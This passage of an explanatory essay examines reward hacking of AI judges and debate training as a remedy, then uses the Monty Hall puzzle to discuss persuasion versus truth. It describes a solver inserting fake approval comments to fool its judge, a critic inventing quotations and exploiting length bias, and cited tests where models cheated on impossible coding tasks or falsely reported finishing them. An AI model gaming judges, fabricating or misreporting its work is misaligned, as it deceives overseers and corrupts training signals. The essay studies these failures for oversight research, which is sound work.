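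The researchers compared this with a baseline without a critic, in which the judge saw only the solution. They also trained a model on the true answers to see what perfect feedback could achieve. They used the true answers only for measurement in the other two versions.

A judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are correct, so the researchers needed a better measure of reliability than accuracy. They chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

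MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects.

In an invented example, a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.61. If the solver then becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.93, while the MCC falls to 0.33.

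### What happened without a critic

The baseline behaved as the argument about approval predicts. The solver's reward kept rising, but the judge's reliability declined steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Gao and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall, though their standard was another model's scores, while this experiment used the true answer.

The solver learned to write comments that imitated the judge or a critic approving its work. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

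In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the letter on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the other remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which makes 704 orders.

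The judge accepted a wrong answer that the solver had surrounded with made-up approval, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but this version of the experiment had no critic.

Such tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model trained on true answers earned much less reward on unseen problems than on those it had trained on, while models trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap. The researchers suggest that the judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas different problems need different mathematics. If so, this is another reason convincing errors can be easier to learn than correct answers.

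A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a model will exploit the judge, as with the automatic checkers that Egashira and colleagues tested. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught models small amounts of known tricks and then trained them on AI judges' verdicts. The first trick to take over was usually one that the model already produced fairly often and that the judge usually accepted. Tricks took over only on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earned a reward.

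The DeepMind researchers also tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver exploited the judge sooner. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The second result is some evidence against the idea that an evaluator can avoid manipulation by checking small steps, although the judge still saw the whole solution at once.

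### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's reliability held for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| What the solver was trained on | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% | Roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

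The researchers say that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, because the critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The 45% figure doesn't mean that debate prevented 45% of the judge hacking or removed 45% of the solver's mistakes.

The percentage is also imprecise because it comes from four training runs with a critic, three without one and only one on true answers. If the run on true answers had peaked at 76% instead of 77.3%, the same improvement would have counted as 62% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

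The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points. A developer training on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't know when to stop training the baseline. With a critic, stopping too late would reduce accuracy much less.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. To keep training stable with the critic, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would probably delay judge hacking as well as progress in mathematics. But the solver's accuracy levelled off when training was about 40% complete, and late in training it still had not developed most of the baseline's tricks, though it took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

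Some of the critic's objections were useful. In one debate, the solver claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic pointed out that this value would require a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, when it had only one real solution. The judge correctly rejected the answer. Other objections were quibbles, such as asking whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex, and these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

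By default, the researchers instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, but the rewards trained it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems correctly. They call this a mild test, since a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than one instructed to deceive.

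### When the critic hacks the judge

In early experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections. Because the judge mistook length for quality, the critic soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

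A solver can learn little from a judge that rejects almost everything. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the solver's expected reward by 0.6. If a dominant critic reduces these rates to 3% and 2%, being right adds only 0.01, a difference that random variation in the judge's votes can easily hide.

The researchers limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward if it wrote more. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Some errors also take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic under any of these limits can't stop the judge from rewarding them.

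In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. They keep only the solver after training, so they would accept a critic that lies as long as the solver improves. They were still unhappy with the critic they got, which used bold type and capital letters and told the judge to find the solution catastrophically wrong. The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can adapt its objection to the solution, while the solver has to anticipate the objection.

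A further test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The researchers trained a critic with access to the true answers during training, in one of two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The model could therefore recognize many errors that it struggled to convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

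### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver then exploited the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With this rebuttal, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critic but no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge.

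This result fits the hope that debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but the arguments themselves were less encouraging. Without a rebuttal, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, which easily persuaded the judge. With a rebuttal, the solver responded in capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because the two sides' exaggerations partly cancelled out.

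### Spurious objections and uncritical judges

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got more mixed results. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution first and condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Accuracy probably kept rising because a correct solution still had a somewhat better chance of being accepted than a wrong one.

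The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models than the one by Wells and colleagues. The DeepMind researchers point out that the earlier solver could already answer most of its problems, and think the team restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. But both critics learned to exploit the judge when they could, so this looks like a general problem with rewarding a critic for every rejection.

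*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic's objections improve a judge's verdicts, without training any model on those verdicts. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with each solution. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate beat consultancy, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. In those three, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was no better than that judge, and debate had no effect.

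The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the reviewed verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. With a critic, it mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Judges in the successful pairings kept checking even when they had a critic.

After adding mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found an improvement in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, but became less confident that judges were evaluating answers independently. Judges did far worse when the critic was wrong, which suggests that much of the benefit came from copying a better-informed critic. The questions the critic got wrong were probably also harder, so copying may not explain the whole drop. The DeepMind critic had a reason to mislead its judge, and copying a critic is safe only when it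 has no such reason.

A commenter reasonably objected that a critic who is free to agree is not really debating, and that the method is closer to an elaborate grading system. These results show that an informed second opinion can help a weak judge, which is easier than showing that a judge can learn from someone who is rewarded for winning.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

To save compute, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research organization, imitated training instead of running it. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. These scores let them calculate how accurate the solver would be if it submitted the highest-scoring of several solutions, and how much that accuracy would change if the critic also chose its most damaging critique.

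On programming problems, selecting solutions only by the judge's approval raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so optimizing for a weak judge does not always lower accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on both the programming problems and the visual puzzles, but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

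Choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. This appears to conflict with the DeepMind researchers' early tests, in which critics that did not train alongside the solver did not improve on the baseline. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. A solver that picks the best of 10 or 20 solutions is limited to tricks it already uses, but a long training run can teach it tricks that an unchanging critic never learns to counter. The study's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

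### Questions without an answer key

Judge hacking was directly observable because the math problems had known answers. Without those answers, the baseline's rising reward would have looked like steady progress. The experiment shows that training on a judge's approval can make a capable model less accurate while appearing to improve it, and that a critic can largely prevent this in at least one setting.

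Mathematics probably also makes the critic's job easier, because a critic can point to one false step and the judge can check it. A weak business plan or a biased summary may have no single error that a critic could identify in 100 words, and an invalid objection can seem as plausible as a valid one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that in such cases an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. However, the mathematics test was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge ruled only on the final answer. Even after the critic found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

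AI judges have exploitable biases outside mathematics too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote another model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge favored certain keywords, so the system had the model begin every explanation with a standard introduction that was full of them but added nothing to the explanation. The judge had matched human verdicts 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

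Another possibility is to reduce the models' incentive to fight. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI models with different answers to a difficult question look for the point on which they disagree, and either may change its position. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the truth, and they did not train the models on the judge's verdicts. Rewarding both models together would risk teaching them to agree on a lie, as Irving and colleagues described.

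The DeepMind researchers want to try debate next on tasks without answer keys, and suggest using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of the correct answers. Comparing the two judges would reveal when a solver is exploiting weaknesses that only the smaller judge has. But if both judges prefer the same kind of wrong answer, the training would appear to have succeeded.

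## True answers that evaluators refuse to believe

The judge in the DeepMind experiment accepted plausible wrong answers. Evaluators can also disbelieve a correct answer because it sounds wrong, and training on their approval then rewards the familiar error. The Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, has a simple answer that most people refuse to believe.

### The puzzle and the letters

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's puzzle. One of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch, because door 2 has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car.

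Marilyn vos Savant received more than 10,000 letters, according to Priceonomics. By her count, which Weiner quotes in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. She replied, "Math answers aren't determined by votes."

Vos Savant was right. Imagine 30 games in which the contestant picks door 1:

- In ten games, the car is behind door 1. The host can open either of the other doors, and opens door 3 in five of these games.
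- In ten games, the car is behind door 2. The host has to open door 3 every time.
- In ten games, the car is behind door 3, so the host never opens it.

The host opens door 3 in 15 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 10 of them, so switching wins two times out of three.

This answer assumes that the host always opens an unchosen door with a goat behind it, and picks at random if there are two. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* points out that the puzzle's usual wording doesn't state these rules. Weiner made a similar objection, that switching would always lose if the host offered it only to contestants who had picked the car. The objection is correct but probably explains few of the letters, because vos Savant said that almost all her correspondents had understood the rules she assumed and still thought she was wrong.

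### What changed people's minds

*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies from several countries in which 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. Most think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. People also expect to regret a loss more if they caused it by switching.

*Convincing people of the Monty Hall Dilemma answer* (Lee and Burns, 2015) compared three ways of presenting the solution to 120 psychology students who had got the puzzle wrong. The students rated how convinced they were that switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1 (completely unconvinced) to 5 (completely convinced). Those who read a two-sentence statement of the answer averaged 2.18. Adding a diagram of the three possible arrangements raised the average to 2.80, and adding 50 simulated games raised it to 3.33, which is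 still close to the middle of the scale.

Students who were better with numbers were less convinced by the plain statement (a correlation of −0.41), but this link disappeared with the simulation. Each group had only 40 students, so the correlations are imprecise. People who usually get such questions right have some reason to trust their own answer over a bare assertion, so hiring more numerate evaluators might not help. Lee and Burns also cite vos Savant's letters as evidence of resistance among academics, but they misread the 65% as the share of letters that came from universities. The academics who wrote to her disagreed less often than the public did.

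Playing the Monty Hall game many times makes people switch more often. In one experiment that Lee and Burns cite, 50 games raised the switching rate from 12% to 55%. But Saenen and colleagues found that players rarely went on to give the correct probabilities, so they had learned that switching wins more often without learning why. Understanding sometimes improved when people were told how the host's choice depends on the contestant's. *The psychology of the Monty Hall problem* reports that people answered correctly more often when they thought in counts of games instead of probabilities and took the host's point of view.

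The method of counting imagined games, used above with 30 games, comes from *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* (Wilcox, 2024). Most participants still got the probabilities wrong after learning it on a related puzzle, but 32% of 50 got them right, compared with none of 50 untrained participants. More people dropped out of the training group, which may have left it with more diligent participants, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

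Vos Savant asked schoolteachers to have their classes play the game and record the results. Abakcus' *Marilyn vos Savant was right all along* reports that agreement with her then rose from 8% to 56% among general readers and from 35% to 71% among academics. These figures probably cover only people who chose to write to her. Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* retells a friend's account in which the mathematician Paul Erdős demanded a reason for switching and became irritated when the friend couldn't give one. A computer simulation eventually persuaded him.

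### Why an honest system has to persuade

Suppose a developer trains a model on this puzzle, and 90% of evaluators prefer the answer that switching makes no difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer scores 2.2 points higher than the right one, so training makes the model give it more often. A model can earn approval for the right answer only by explaining it well enough to change the evaluators' minds.

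A developer worried about manipulation might penalize answers that change evaluators' minds. But when most evaluators already believe the wrong answer, this would mainly penalize the right one, because it has to change far more minds to be accepted.

Rewarding persuasiveness is not safe either, because it can make an evaluator's acceptance worthless as evidence. Wilcox uses the law of likelihood, by which evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the evidence, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds. In the Monty Hall problem, if the player picks door 1, the host is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and has a 50% chance of opening it if the car is behind door 1. The ratio is 2, so door 2 becomes twice as likely as door 1.

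The same rule applies to a judge's acceptance. The table uses invented rates and assumes that half of all claims are true.

| Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Ratio | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| Argued with skill that helps both | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Argued with skill that mainly helps truth | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

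When claims are stated plainly, the judge rejects most of the true ones, but acceptance doubles the odds that a claim is true. If every claim is argued skillfully, the judge accepts far more true claims, but the developer learns almost nothing from acceptance about whether a claim is true. If the judge accepts 90% of true claims, it must accept no more than 45% of false ones for acceptance to at least double the odds.

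If acceptance is the reward, a model gains much more from learning to persuade than from learning to be right. Being right raises a plain claim's average reward by 0.10 and a skillfully argued claim's by only 0.05. Arguing skillfully raises the average reward by 0.70 for true claims and 0.75 for false ones.

Different rows of the table apply in different settings. When Khan and colleagues' debaters quoted from stories, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In the conspiracy experiments, models that were free to lie were about equally persuasive for truth and falsehood. Evaluators may also overlook the ratio even when they know it. In Wilcox's untrained group, 80% of participants knew how likely the host was to open door 3 in each case, yet judged the two closed doors equally likely to hide the prize. Someone who finds an AI's argument convincing could similarly forget to ask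 how convincing its argument for a false claim would have been.

### Mathematics that anyone can check

Some surprising claims don't depend on an evaluator's impression. In 1939, the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These maps turn one set of coordinates into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, and is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so two different starting points can never end up in the same place.

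In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, gives the formula, which turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet Fortune (2026) reports that three different inputs give the same output. For example, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by substitution. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two formulas take only slightly longer to check.

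*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports an independent check of the result with the proof program Isabelle. Others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. Because of these checks, nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or find either of them persuasive, to accept the result. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension above two, while the two-dimensional case remains open.

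An AI judge relying on memory could still have rejected this result. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open, presumably because its training data predated the news. A judge with the same outdated belief could correct itself by doing the calculation.

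### Safety assessments that nobody can easily check

Developers may increasingly rely on AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. The paper considers an assessment that estimates the probability that a new system is not pursuing a hidden goal.

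A skeptic can test the Monty Hall answer by playing the game. Testing an advanced AI as directly would mean giving it real opportunities to cause serious harm, which is too dangerous. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways.

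AI agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than human researchers' errors, because training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that people can't follow.

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose that each of ten studies, taken alone, doubles the odds that a system is safe. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a 50% chance to 99.9%. If all ten repeat the same evidence in different forms, they double the odds only once, and the chance is 67%. Reviewers could check each study and find no mistake, because the mistake would be in treating the studies as independent when combining them.

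Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgment. Physicists long believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a wrong assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

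That may be too pessimistic about present systems, whose failures give researchers some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Developers can learn from these failures while they do little harm. The concern is stronger for later systems if they fail in ways that tests on weaker ones never revealed.

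Wrongly rejecting a safety assessment may delay a useful system, but wrongly accepting one could be catastrophic. A reviewer's acceptance therefore needs to be strong evidence that the assessment is correct, and it would be weaker evidence if skillful writing made every assessment more convincing, correct or not.

### Where explanation becomes manipulation

Honest persuasion is especially hard to distinguish from manipulation when a weak argument leads to a true conclusion. In a popular explanation of the Monty Hall answer, door 1 starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, nothing the host does can change this, and so door 2 must have the remaining 2/3. Wilcox compares such explanations to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, because they give the same answer even when the host behaves differently.

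| What the host does | True chance that door 2 has the car | Chance according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if both other doors hide one | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always reveals a goat, but opens door 3 only 10% of the time when both other doors hide one | 10/11 | 2/3 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 0 | 2/3 |

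Someone who gives this explanation may believe it, so they aren't necessarily manipulating anyone. But a listener who finds it convincing would be just as convinced when it is wrong. Training on that listener's approval would reward the explanation whether or not it fits the host's rules.

Demonstrations can have the same weakness. Saenen and colleagues describe computer experiments in which researchers varied how often switching won, from 10% to 90% of games. People switched more when switching won more often. A programmer could therefore rig a simulation to persuade people of a false result. Playing with real cards is better evidence, because skeptics can shuffle and deal the cards themselves.

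An explanation can also sway the reader by which true facts it mentions. "Two closed doors remain, and one of them hides the car" suggests that switching makes no difference, while "Your first choice is wrong two times out of three" suggests switching. Every explanation leaves something out, so selecting facts can't count as manipulation by itself. The statement about two closed doors misleads because it omits the host's rule, which changes the conclusion.

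An argument for a correct verdict can still mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an AI arguing for the right verdict can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. For instance, an AI asked whether a safety test was valid could answer correctly but mention only results that make the tested system look safe, and an evaluator who checked only the verdict would not detect this.

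### Mistaken moral advice

A well-meaning system could reach a false conclusion and persuade people of it. Some writers on AI safety worry about this especially for moral questions, which have no answer key and can't be tested the way the Monty Hall problem can, by playing the game. If professional philosophers rated a model's moral arguments and a developer trained on the ratings, the model would learn what convinces philosophers. A very persuasive system might then win wide support for a bad principle, and people who had accepted it might see no reason to reconsider. Their agreement would not prove the principle right, because many people can agree on something false, as the thousands who wrote to vos Savant to dispute her answer did.

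Distrusting every surprising moral argument would be a mistake too. Many people once rejected the view that slavery is wrong, and a rule against changing minds would have kept them from correcting that error.

Restricting the methods of persuasion may also offer less protection against a capable AI. People generally object to changing someone's mind through weeks of sleep deprivation and repetition but accept calm conversation, partly because it usually leaves the listener able to disagree. If an AI could change almost anyone's mind about almost anything through conversation, its calm tone would no longer be reassuring.

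### Rewarding evidence instead of conviction

One proposal is to penalize a model for convincing evaluators of claims known to be false. Suppose the reward is +1 when an evaluator accepts a true claim, −1 when they accept a false one, and 0 when they reject a claim. Persuasion then increases the model's reward only when the claim is true. With the invented acceptance rates above, skillful argument raises the average reward for true claims from 0.20 to 0.90 and lowers it for false ones from −0.10 to −0.85.

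This requires questions with known answers. For moral questions and safety assessments, developers would have to hope that the habit carried over, and Bowkis and colleagues note that they couldn't directly measure whether it had. A model might learn to be careful only on the kinds of questions that people can check.

Developers could also reward evidence that others can test, such as a formal proof, code that a separate team can run, or a prediction that later comes true. The model would then earn nothing for merely convincing the evaluator. This would have favored the Jacobian counterexample from the start, and vos Savant's answer as soon as somebody played enough games. In ethics, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises but not that the premises are right. In safety research, a second team can repeat an experiment on a weak model, but people still have to judge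 what the result means for a stronger one. Rewarding checkable evidence could also draw research away from more important questions and towards ones whose answers are easy to check.
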